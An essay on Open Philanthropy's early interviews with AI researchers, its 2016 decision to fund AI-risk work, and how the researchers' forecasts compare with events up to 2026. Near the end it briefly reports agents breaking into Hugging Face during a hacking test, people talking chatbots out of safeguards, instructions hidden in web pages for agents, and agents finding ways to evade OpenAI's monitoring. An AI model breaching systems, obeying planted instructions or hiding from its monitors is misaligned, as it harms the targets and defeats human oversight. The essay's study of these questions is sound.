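# Open Philanthropy's Conversations with AI Researchers and Its Decision to Fund Work on AI Risk

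## Whom Open Philanthropy asked, and what it published

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is an American grantmaker and an early funder of work on the risks of artificial intelligence. It began as a project within GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the best to donors. Between 2012 and 2016, staff of the two organisations questioned AI researchers about the future of their field and its dangers. They published summaries, known as conversation notes, of some of these talks. In May 2016, Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority.

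The decision was largely Holden Karnofsky's. 80,000 Hours (2018), a careers-advice organisation, introduced him as the founder of GiveWell and then of Open Philanthropy. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna provided the money, according to a 2016 article, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Open Philanthropy deliberately gave key individuals, including Karnofsky, "major weight" in choosing causes. The staff judged a cause by its importance (how much is at stake), its neglectedness (how little others do about it) and its tractability (whether money can help).

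### The investigation in order

GiveWell began looking into AI risk partly because many of its readers were interested in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit, formerly the Singularity Institute, that worked on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. According to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, staff spoke with Jasen Murray and others from MIRI in February 2011, and with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and major MIRI donor, the same year. Karnofsky wrote a post about MIRI's work in 2012. In 2013 he and two scientific advisers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, met with MIRI to discuss its strategy.

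Both had already talked with him in December 2012, at a gathering summarised in GiveWell's *December 2, 2012 meeting about meta-research*. Meta-research is the study of how science works. Eight scientists and engineers told Karnofsky about overpriced laboratory equipment, the study of ageing and psychology experiments that nobody repeats. The summary has nine bullet points on machine learning, covering matters such as shared code and data sets, but AI risk did not come up. Amodei, Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, who was then a theoretical computer scientist at Berkeley, all attended and reappear in the AI interviews.

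Those interviews began in February 2014. Staff already knew the arguments that AI could be dangerous, and they wanted to find out why mainstream computer scientists had hardly engaged with them. Alexander Berger, a GiveWell analyst, and Steinhardt, a graduate student at Stanford, interviewed two senior professors that month. GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* records their interview with the chair of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, and its *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* records their interview with the Berkeley professor who co-wrote a leading textbook on AI. Berger then interviewed a professor at Oregon State University without Steinhardt, for GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014*.

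The staff then paused, having heard that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large risks from technology, would hold a conference on this topic in January 2015. Until the conference, which they attended, they did little beyond reading major new work such as *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Soon after the conference, Open Philanthropy named AI risk as a priority in a March 2015 update, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). It later gave FLI $1,186,000 so that its first round of research grants could cover more projects. In March and April, Karnofsky held two long sessions with Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, a neural network researcher. These three early-career researchers were the technical advisers he relied on most. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt*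 (2015) is the longest note in the series.

Nick Beckstead, a research analyst, did three interviews in May. Open Philanthropy published them as *A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015*, *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* and *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015*. Eckersley was chief computer scientist of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. In July Beckstead and Karnofsky asked a Stanford doctoral student about robots (*A conversation with Russell Stewart, July 29, 2015*). In August another analyst, Luke Muehlhauser, asked two people the same question about computer security (*A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* and *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015*).

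### The report of August 2015

GiveWell published the first full statement of the case, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), the same month. Open Philanthropy also keeps the text on its own site. It is a shallow investigation, the in-house term for a brief study that helps staff decide whether a cause deserves more research. GiveWell warned that it had spent a fixed amount of time on the study and had not vetted the result to its usual standard. The study was meant to inform priorities, but it came out five months after Open Philanthropy had named AI risk as one, so it is partly an explanation of a choice already made.

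The staff described two main kinds of danger. Accident risk, which they discussed as loss of control, is the risk that an AI system does great harm by pursuing a goal its makers did not intend. They borrowed Bostrom's example of a factory AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and that converts the Earth into them. They stressed that the worry is that a very intelligent machine would carry out a badly specified goal to the letter, not that it would misunderstand its makers. Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use powerful AI to do great harm, for instance in war, in cyberattacks or to control a population.

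As evidence on neglectedness, the report noted that MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford each spent about $1 million a year, and that Elon Musk had just given FLI $10 million. As evidence on tractability, it cited the research topics that FLI had listed for applicants, such as proving that a system has the properties its designers want. The staff admitted that they were very unsure about the danger itself, including when machines might match people across most professions, whether such machines would act as agents with goals of their own, and how fast they would pass from below human ability to above it. They concluded that a plausible danger with very large stakes was worth preparing for even under extreme uncertainty.

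The report draws a weak inference from an FLI open letter in favour of work on "robust and beneficial" AI. Many well-known researchers had signed it, but the staff could not tell whether they meant to endorse the worry about loss of control. If they did, Open Philanthropy took this as grounds for more concern. If they did not, it took their silence as a sign that the people best placed to examine the danger were failing to do so, and it counted that as grounds for concern too. An observation that supports the same conclusion either way cannot count for much. The second reading does support the claim that the danger is neglected, but it doesn't show how large the danger is.

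The staff also wrote that they had looked hard for sophisticated arguments against preparing, and had approached senior computer scientists for them. They found what they heard largely unconvincing, and cited a debate on Edge.org about Bostrom's book as a fair sample. GiveWell added that "not all notes are public", so outsiders can read the Edge debate and the notes on the three professors but cannot check the rest of the search.

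### The decision, and the notes on record

In April 2016 Karnofsky and Berger interviewed Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who doubted there would be a hard takeoff, a very fast rise of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* is the last public note from before the decision. Karnofsky's posts followed in May. The main one is Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*. Its central term is "transformative AI", which means AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky called the cause highly neglected because most of the large field of AI research was not aimed at reducing risks. The case rested partly on the public notes and more on conversations that Open Philanthropy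 never published.

On 26 May, after the decision was public, Karnofsky and Helen Toner, a research analyst, spoke to Eckersley and a colleague about policy and strategy. Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley and Dr. Jeremy Gillula* (2016), therefore cannot have influenced the decision, though they appear among the notes that could have.

Thirteen public notes have some claim to belong to the investigation:

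| Date | Interviewee | Interviewer | Stated subject | Pages (approx.) | Notes by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Dec 2012 | Amodei, Steinhardt, Christiano and five others | Karnofsky | How science works | 7 | GiveWell |
| 19 Feb 2014 | Tom Mitchell | Berger, Steinhardt | Social implications of AI research | 3 | GiveWell |
| 28 Feb 2014 | Stuart Russell | Berger, Steinhardt | Social implications of AI research | 5 | GiveWell |
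| 28 Apr 2014 | Tom Dietterich | Berger | Social implications of AI; improving safety research | 4 | GiveWell |
| 21 Mar and 28 Apr 2015 | Olah, Amodei, Steinhardt | Karnofsky | Machine learning | 16 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2 May 2015 | Paul Christiano | Beckstead | Risks of AI | 1 | Open Philanthropy |
| 4 May 2015 | Nick Bostrom | Beckstead | Global catastrophic risks from science and technology | 6 | Open Philanthropy |
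| 27 May 2015 | Peter Eckersley | Beckstead | AI issues, present and speculative | 8 | Open Philanthropy |
| 29 July 2015 | Russell Stewart | Beckstead, Karnofsky | Robotics | 6 | Open Philanthropy |
| 4 Aug 2015 | Peter Eckersley | Muehlhauser | Which neglected security research could matter for advanced AI | 5 | Open Philanthropy |
| 19 Aug 2015 | Jacob Steinhardt | Muehlhauser | The same security question | 2 | Open Philanthropy |
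| 20 Apr 2016 | Robin Hanson | Karnofsky, Berger | Why he doubts a hard takeoff | – | Open Philanthropy |
| 26 May 2016 | Eckersley, Jeremy Gillula | Karnofsky, Toner | Policy and strategy for long-term AI outcomes | 5 | Open Philanthropy |

Related notes include the records of the early MIRI meetings and *A conversation with Robin Hanson* (Berger, 2014), which covers an earlier conversation with Hanson. Open Philanthropy continued to publish conversation notes after deciding to fund work on AI risk. *Carl Shulman, Research Associate, Future of Humanity Institute*, from August 2016, is about which kinds of beings deserve moral concern. No public notes of conversations with AI researchers from 2017 or 2018 have turned up, though some may exist. GiveWell (2018) did post a transcript from that period, without fully checking it, of Karnofsky speaking at a research event in New York.

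### What a conversation note is good for

In the thirteen notes, staff summarized what they took to be the main points rather than transcribing the conversations, and nearly every note includes a line to that effect. According to GiveWell's *Notes from Research Conversations*, the people involved approved every note on its public list, and some notes were later edited to correct errors, remove confidential information or add something new.

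The notes are therefore decent evidence of what interviewees were willing to stand behind in public, but poor evidence of how sure they sounded or who raised a topic. The note on Mitchell's interview is a rare exception on the last point, because it records that GiveWell asked about extremely intelligent AI, after two pages on privacy and computer viruses. In the long note on the conversation with Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt, it is often impossible to tell which of them held a given view.

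As evidence that Russell shared Bostrom's concern, GiveWell's 2015 report includes a passage, in quotation marks, about how hard it is to give a machine acceptable goals. The passage matches, sentence for sentence, the summary that GiveWell staff wrote of their interview with him. Russell had presumably approved the wording, but it is not a record of what he said aloud, and the quotation marks make it easy to mistake for one.

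The notes also vary widely in length and subject. Christiano's contain three numbered points, mostly about how a funder's money would affect the field. The sixteen pages of notes with the technical advisers survey machine learning, from speech recognition to the faults of peer review. In them, Open Philanthropy gave reducing AI risk one line in a list of goals that industry might neglect, alongside government operations and internet bandwidth in Kenya. Bostrom spent about two pages on AI safety before moving on to nanotechnology, mood-enhancing drugs and the slaughter of fish. Eckersley's first interview is mainly about government surveillance and drones, and Stewart's does not discuss AI risk at all. Of the notes from before 2016 that are longer than a page, only Russell's are mostly about the dangers of very capable AI.

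### How staff found people, and who is missing

Some interviewees came by referral. Mitchell suggested Dietterich, and Berger interviewed him ten weeks later. The technical advisers recommended a roboticist who knew machine learning, and Stewart's interview followed in July. Russell suggested Bostrom, though Beckstead hardly needed the suggestion. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* shows that Beckstead was a research fellow that month at the institute Bostrom directed. Mitchell and Russell both named Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, who had convened a panel on the long-term future of AI, and Stewart listed four robotics professors, but none of the thirteen published notes is with any of these five people. Dietterich's and Christiano's notes contain no referrals.

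Open Philanthropy relied on acquaintances at least as much as on referrals. Steinhardt, who was also advising Open Philanthropy, appears in five of the thirteen notes, answering questions in three and asking them in two. Muehlhauser had been executive director of MIRI before he joined the staff. He or Beckstead took part in six of the seven interviews of 2015, so most of that year's questions came from people who had worked at the two institutes best known for concern about AI. This would have shaped whom they interviewed and what they asked, though it need not have distorted the answers.

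Excluding the 2012 meeting, the published conversations were with twelve people. Three were senior professors of AI. The only two then working on AI in industry, Amodei at Baidu and Olah at Google, were early in their careers. None of the twelve ran a leading laboratory, and none was among the best-known pioneers of deep learning, the method behind the progress that had prompted the inquiry. All were men, and all worked in the United States or at Oxford. None was a serving official or military officer, although misuse by governments was one of the report's two main concerns. Some people from these missing groups may well have talked to Open Philanthropy in private.

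## What the researchers predicted, checked against 2026

Few of the interviewees' statements are checkable forecasts. Nobody gave a numerical probability, and hardly anyone gave a date. The single page of notes from Christiano's conversation contains nothing to score, and Bostrom talked mostly about research strategy. The other notes do contain a fair number of claims about where AI was heading, and many of these can be judged as of December 2026.

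### Danger and incentives

Mitchell gave the clearest timeframe. In February 2014 he told GiveWell that advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years (that is, until at least 2034), and that computer viruses and privacy were more serious problems.

If he meant that AI would cause no catastrophe before then, the forecast is undecided, with more than seven years still to run. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests advanced AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models from the AI company Anthropic posed a low risk of catastrophe. If he meant that well-informed people would have no reason to worry, he was already wrong by 2026. METR also thought these models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, argued in September 2026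 that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. He called on the industry to slow down, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

Open Philanthropy's staff roughly agreed with Mitchell about timing. They wrote in their August 2015 report that the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away. They disagreed with him mainly about how much preparation such a distant danger deserved.

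Mitchell also reasoned that AI was unlike a virus, because researchers had few incentives to build a system that threatened society. That is true but not very reassuring. A virus's author intends harm, but the worry about AI was that people would create the danger unintentionally by building very capable systems for ordinary commercial reasons. Mitchell could imagine a threat arising by accident, but only in the very long run.

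In April 2014 Dietterich also told GiveWell that there might be no strong economic incentive to develop artificial general intelligence, a machine with much of a human's range of decision-making and learning. He thought there was much less money in automating tasks that people already do well than in automating tasks that machines do better. He was wrong, because companies now pay for general-purpose models to write, program and answer customers, which people already did well, since a machine can do this work faster and more cheaply. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In 2026 it had been growing at an annual rate of 8-fold.

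Two months before Dietterich's interview, Russell correctly described the incentives to GiveWell. He said they were immense, and that a marginal improvement in an algorithm could be worth billions of dollars. He expected a race to improve and deploy the technology once it existed, as there had been with nuclear weapons. Eckersley and his colleague Gillula likewise told Open Philanthropy in May 2016 that an AI arms race would be very difficult to prevent. Anthropic's conduct is decent evidence that such a race is under way. When METR studied the company, Anthropic removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

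Russell added that regulation might struggle to keep up. That looks right so far, though "might" makes it hard to get wrong. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the clearest tripwire for AI that speeds up AI research is one that Anthropic wrote for itself. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's safety policy has a threshold for progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. In early November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thought that it already had. Outsiders have so little information that Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to subpoena the company.

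### Self-improvement

Dietterich did not rule out a chain reaction in which machines keep improving machine intelligence, but he saw no evidence that one was likely. In the 2000s he had worked on CALO, a digital assistant funded by the Pentagon's research agency that was supposed to learn from experience. It could run for about a week before it filled its disk drives. He thought storage limits like this would prevent such systems' capabilities from growing exponentially.

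Memory was not the limit that mattered, because improvement can continue without any single machine remembering everything. Dietterich was picturing one machine that runs for a long time and accumulates experiences. Developers instead train one model after another, and their staff use each model to help build the next.

Hanson made a more careful and narrower argument to Open Philanthropy in April 2016. He argued against a hard takeoff in which a single AI gains a decisive advantage over everyone else within days or weeks. Staff had told him they saw some possibility that a few more advances, each about as significant as deep learning, would be enough for AI to match people in crucial ways. Hanson thought this very unlikely because the brain seemed to him to contain many modules with different structures. A single task may use several of them, so improving one module does little for the whole.

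Hanson accepted that growth rates might rise massively in the near future, but he did not expect one superintelligent machine to be the cause. As support, he pointed to ecosystems, economies and large programs, which mostly improve through many small changes. Google's software gave it a large advantage in its own industry, but a small one relative to the world economy. Rivals can usually copy an innovation or trade with the innovator, which is why, in his view, the Industrial Revolution did not give Europe a decisive advantage. Economists have models in which growth feeds on itself explosively, but this rarely happens in practice.

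METR's assessment is the best public evidence on whether AI is now speeding up AI research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing data on models, computing power and staffing and interviewing about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

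The figure of two is uncertain. It rests on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz concedes that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with one sudden jump and no other change of pace. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, so readers cannot fully check its conclusion.

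Even so, a twofold speed-up would mean that AI is doing a great deal. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, estimated how much:

- Progress depends on computing power and on how efficiently researchers use it. If only efficiency is improving faster than before, it has to more than double its pace to double the pace of the whole. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 times.
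- Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × computing power). To multiply that rate by k with the same computing power, labour must rise by k², which is 4 to 9 times for k between 2 and 3.
- Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Allowing for this, Cotra guessed that AI now multiplies researchers' labour about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelvefold.

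This arithmetic gives Hanson's view some support, since a tenfold gain in labour only doubles progress. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Dietterich's reason was therefore wrong, and his conclusion is still unsettled. AI clearly speeds up AI research at Anthropic, but a single doubling is not yet a chain reaction. Hanson's main forecast is also unsettled. A doubling over a year is much slower than a takeoff in days or weeks, but METR did not investigate whether one company or system could pull decisively ahead. His view of intelligence has held up less well, because one general method, training very large networks on text, improved translation, summarising, programming and mathematics together. That is hard to reconcile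 with his claim that an insight in one area would not carry over to many others. Gillula expected AI to advance through a gradual series of software releases, and so far he has been right.

As late as September 2019, Hanson thought people should wait to put much effort into AI risk because they would know more later, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. People do know more now, but if Cotra's extrapolation is even roughly right, they have little time left to use that knowledge.

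### Capabilities

The technical advisers talked about progress itself. In the spring of 2015 they gave Open Philanthropy a list of 22 areas under the heading of "likely and/or hoped for" progress over the next five years or so. A list that long, which mixes hopes with expectations, can hardly miss. It includes online dating and the management of a city's power grid. The advisers also named jobs that AI might automate, without giving a date. The prospects that are easiest to check are these:

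| Prospect | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Language translation | Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016; machine translation is now routine | Right |
| Voice recognition | Dictation and voice assistants are in everyday use | Right |
| Dialogue systems | Chatbots that accept corrections reached a mass public with ChatGPT in late 2022 | Right, but more than two years late |
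| Text summary | Chatbots summarise long documents on request | Right |
| Self-driving cars | Driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities; people still drive most cars | Right about progress; too vague to score beyond that |
| Ability "in principle" to automate much factory work | The advisers named no test for such an ability | Too vague to score |
| Program synthesis (no date) | AI writes software from instructions in plain English | Right |
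| Routine mathematics (no date) | AI proves theorems that had defeated professional mathematicians | Right, and far too modest |

The advisers' prediction about dialogue held up better than it may seem. In 2015, if someone asked Siri for a flight to Bermuda and got one to New Jersey, replying "No, I meant Bermuda" did not help. The advisers identified this as the problem to fix, and chatbots can now handle such corrections.

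The advisers gave numbers only for speech recognition. The best systems of 2015 got about 30% of words wrong in noisy conditions, and about 6–7% when one person spoke into a good microphone with no background noise. The advisers thought that cutting these error rates about fourfold, to 7 or 8% in noise and under 2% in clean audio, might bring much wider use. Speech recognition did become much more widely used, but it is impossible to check whether that took a fourfold improvement, because the note does not specify which recordings the figures are based on, and error rates vary widely between sets of recordings.

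The advisers' longer-term predictions were better. Most of the recent successes at the time had come from supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples labelled by people, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog". The advisers expected that once researchers had made the easiest advances there, two other approaches might matter more: learning from unlabelled data, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions bring rewards. Developers of today's leading models use both, first training a network on a huge body of text and then using reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks. The same list also includes less interesting entries, such as detecting when a time series changes its behaviour.

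Olah passed on a complaint from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, that the field was neglecting unlabelled data. There was several orders of magnitude more unlabelled data than labelled data, so the field could be missing a lot. Labels are expensive because a person has to supply each one. A language model avoids this expense in its first stage of training, called pretraining, by learning to predict the next word of a text. The text already contains the answer, so any sentence on the internet can serve as a training example. Developers used pretraining to turn the surplus of unlabelled data into general ability.

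No public note from the investigation treats large language models as the main route to advanced AI. The advisers did mention that some networks were good at predicting the next word in a sentence, but only as an example of what such networks could do. In the same conversation, they described learning from unlabelled data mainly as sorting similar items into groups, which would not naturally lead someone to think of a chatbot.

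The advisers also said that going from 90% to 100% automation of a job brings a disproportionate gain. This claim is still undecided, but the automation of Anthropic's research may soon be a good test of it. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which AI leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

### Misuse and control

The sceptics and the worried researchers largely agreed about misuse. Mitchell expected machine learning to make computer viruses behave more intelligently, and pointed out that criminals, unlike AI researchers, had a motive to build something harmful. Dietterich thought malware that mutates over time was feasible, though it had not yet appeared. He also expected programs that imitate bank customers, and bots that try to move share prices by spreading false information on social networks. In August 2015 Steinhardt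 told Open Philanthropy that AI would let small groups of hackers control many more machines and use stolen personal data to impersonate people.

The researchers were right about the kinds of misuse. Criminals now use AI to write malicious code, imitate real people and run fake accounts. But nobody said how common or damaging such attacks would be, so their forecasts can't be scored on scale. Eckersley was just as noncommittal about armed drones, telling Open Philanthropy that they might make terrorism cheaper but that the resulting increase in attacks could be zero. Steinhardt's most dramatic example, in which hackers use AI to direct a hijacked fleet of self-driving cars, remains hypothetical.

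He was more original about attacks on AI itself. In the same August 2015 interview, he warned that AI-based security systems might be vulnerable to an equivalent of social engineering, the trick of talking an employee into handing over a password. He was right. People regularly talk chatbots out of their safeguards, and attackers hide instructions in web pages for AI agents to follow.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. It was one of the most serious incidents of the year, and no criminal was involved. METR later investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and collaborated. Eckersley and Gillula had come closest to foreseeing such an attack. In May 2016 they discussed a government contest in which programs would hack one another, and thought that a winning program could, at least conceptually,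 find weaknesses in other systems by itself. But they worried mainly that someone would turn such a program into malware.

Russell was more hopeful about control. He expected advanced AI to be much easier to police than engineered diseases, because building it would take substantial infrastructure and expertise, while nearly anyone could splice genes into bacteria in a basic laboratory. He suggested the restrictions on nuclear technology as a possible template. So far he has been right about what the most advanced systems require, and only a few companies can afford to train them. It is still unclear whether this makes AI easier to police, partly because a finished model is a file that someone can copy. Eckersley and Gillula warned that a system with open access to the internet would be extremely hard to protect from theft, and that a company might need about ten years to build adequate defences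 against expert thieves. Inspectors would also have to know which models exist, and the companies' strongest models are often unreleased.

Mitchell, who was among the least worried, made the most prescient remark about control. He described his own Never-Ending Language Learner, a program that learned language by reading passively, and said that researchers wanted to make such systems more active, perhaps by letting them send emails or run web pages. He said that as these systems grew more sophisticated, people might no longer understand what they were doing or why, and that a system with some motive to obscure its behaviour might do unexpected harm. This fairly describes an AI agent built on a language model, except that Mitchell placed the threat in the very long run. AI companies now monitor their own agents for this kind of behaviour, and METR has tested the monitoring at both OpenAI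 and Anthropic. At OpenAI it found several ways for an agent to escape notice, which shows that hiding is possible but does not show that any system has a lasting motive to do it.

### Senior professors and junior advisers

Mitchell and Dietterich were the least worried of the senior professors. Dietterich was wrong about the commercial incentives. Mitchell was right that few researchers had reason to build a threatening system, but he took too much comfort from it. The three junior advisers mostly picked the right directions for research. Hanson had said in April 2016 that young AI researchers tend to be optimistic and to believe that the field's problems are close to solved, which was a reason to trust the juniors less, but ten years later that optimism looks like the better guide.

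This doesn't justify a general rule. Russell was as senior as the other two professors, and his predictions held up as well as anyone's. Mitchell and Dietterich foresaw misuse at least as clearly as Steinhardt, and more than a year earlier. The groups also answered different questions. GiveWell asked the professors about the social effects and dangers of AI. The advisers spoke a year later, when they had seen more of deep learning's results, and discussed where their own field might make progress. None of them said in these public notes when AI would match people, whereas Mitchell risked a prediction.

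There are also too few claims to rank the researchers. Most made two or three that can be scored, so one more good or bad answer would change the order. Without probabilities, we can't distinguish a confident mistake from a cautious one. Mitchell's "probably", for example, could have meant 55% or 95%. Anyone choosing claims in 2026 also knows how things turned out, and so is more likely to pick a striking success, such as Bengio's point about unlabelled data, than the rest of the 22-item list it appeared in.

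## How conversations became a 10% estimate and a priority

Open Philanthropy's case for making AI risk a priority depended on an estimate that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Karnofsky (2016) gave this estimate in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, four years after he had been a prominent critic of MIRI. The public notes contain no probabilities.

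### From critic to advocate

Karnofsky first encountered the arguments about AI risk in 2007. He recalled in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that he found them intriguing but didn't feel qualified to judge them. He gave most weight to how few people with seemingly relevant expertise endorsed them, and he assumed the experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to make.

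In May 2012 Karnofsky published his best guess at the missing counterargument in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of MIRI that distinguished tools from agents. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his example of a tool, Google Maps. The program plans routes far better than he could, but it has no goal of its own to maximise. It displays a route for the user to follow, whereas an agent would act on its plan. He argued that if people could build advanced AI as a tool, much of the danger MIRI described would disappear. Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, replied that the objections were either correct, especially about the organisation's past competence, or wrong in ways that MIRI had not yet explained clearly. He later reviewed the evidence on AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy.

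Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He gathered that their colleagues mostly took no interest in the risks, or feared looking unserious, and often had no concrete reason for dismissing the risks. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Instead, Russell agreed with its central worry, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak and saw no researcher make the argument he had made about tools. Reports from the FLI conference in January 2015 convinced him that there was no hidden counterargument. He concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the subject. The excitement about reinforcement learning also made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools.

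In 2012 Karnofsky counted the experts' silence against MIRI, but by 2015 he took it as a sign of neglect. The reversal is reasonable, because he had guessed why they were silent, looked for the arguments that his guess implied and failed to find good ones. It does depend on his having judged those arguments fairly, and much of what he knew about researchers' opinions came from friends. He was also right to drop the point about tools. Chatbots began as something close to tools, and companies then turned them into agents because agents can do more.

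### What would count as transformative

Karnofsky gave two definitions of transformative AI. The rough one, a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, leaves much to judgement, so he added a detailed one, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

- **Research.** AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a change.
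- **Jobs.** AI systems could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- **AI-centred technology.** Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology that is itself a form of AI becomes the main driver of such a change.

Neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought anything that met the detailed one would very probably meet the rough one. Both are deliberately broader than the usual terms, such as "high-level machine intelligence", which means AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A system that greatly accelerated biology but could do little else wouldn't meet that definition, yet it could still be transformative. The broader definitions make the estimate higher because they include more kinds of AI that could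 be developed within 20 years.

### Where the 10% came from

Karnofsky was fairly confident, but not highly confident, that the most thorough investigation possible would put the chance at 10% or more. He was highly confident that it would put the chance at 1% or more.

He began with surveys of experts, mainly because he thought readers would expect them. The one he considered most useful had asked leading researchers for the year by which they saw a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, both within the 20 years he was considering. But he thought respondents were answering off the cuff, without breaking the problem into parts. People who answer such surveys may be enthusiasts, which would make their dates too early, but they may also have overlooked the large amounts of money and talent then entering the field, which would make their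 dates too late. Trends in computing were no more useful for forecasting, because even if computers already matched the brain's processing power, he could infer little from that about what people could get them to do.

He was right to distrust surveys. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median estimate was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

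Karnofsky's discussions with Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt mattered most. They focused on whether AI would need many specialised insights or only a few general ones. He thought that existing knowledge of brains and computers fit either possibility, but that deep learning had given some support to the second. In a standard test of image recognition, the best system's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained person. A single system had also learned to play many Atari games without special tuning for each. Karnofsky saw a "live possibility" that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning would be enough for transformative AI, an idea Hanson had rejected a few weeks earlier.

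To test it, the three advisers spent several months listing what they called "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do but researchers had not yet reproduced in machines. They also discussed what research might solve each problem. Open Philanthropy then invited three more early-career researchers to a meeting at its offices, and the six refined the list together. Karnofsky concluded that it wasn't clear the list was very long, though the group might have missed a lot. He thought some problems might share a solution, and extensions of deep learning might solve many of them. He saw none that clearly required decades of trial and error. His one example of a problem that might prove very hard and slow everything down was learning from unlabelled data, which developers of language models later based their method on.

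The six researchers also had their own views on the odds. Taken together, these pointed to a chance of "10% or greater", and Karnofsky concluded the same. His estimate was therefore largely theirs. He trusted them and had checked that nothing else contradicted it.

He said that a longer and more varied list of problems would have lowered his estimate, as would lower odds from the advisers or, to a lesser extent, much later dates in the surveys. He also compared the estimate with other forecasts, such as at most a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years. These comparisons mattered to him because he had long rejected "Pascal's mugging", the argument that a large enough prize justifies a bet, however small the chance of winning. He therefore wanted a probability he had investigated rather than one he merely couldn't rule out.

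He only partly succeeded. One of his closing arguments was that he could find no solid justification for a figure below 10%. But he also wrote that there was no solid basis for any estimate, so the same argument applies to a figure above 10%. The only reason the post gives for setting the threshold at 10% rather than 5% is that the advisers' views pointed to that figure.

### Friends, strangers and sceptics

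Karnofsky acknowledged the advisers' limits. They were junior, did not represent the field, and were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He relied on them because they knew the latest research, would give estimates as probabilities, and were willing to spend months on speculative work that would do little for their careers. That last condition probably biased the group, because a researcher who thinks transformative AI is a century away has little reason to spend months listing the obstacles to it.

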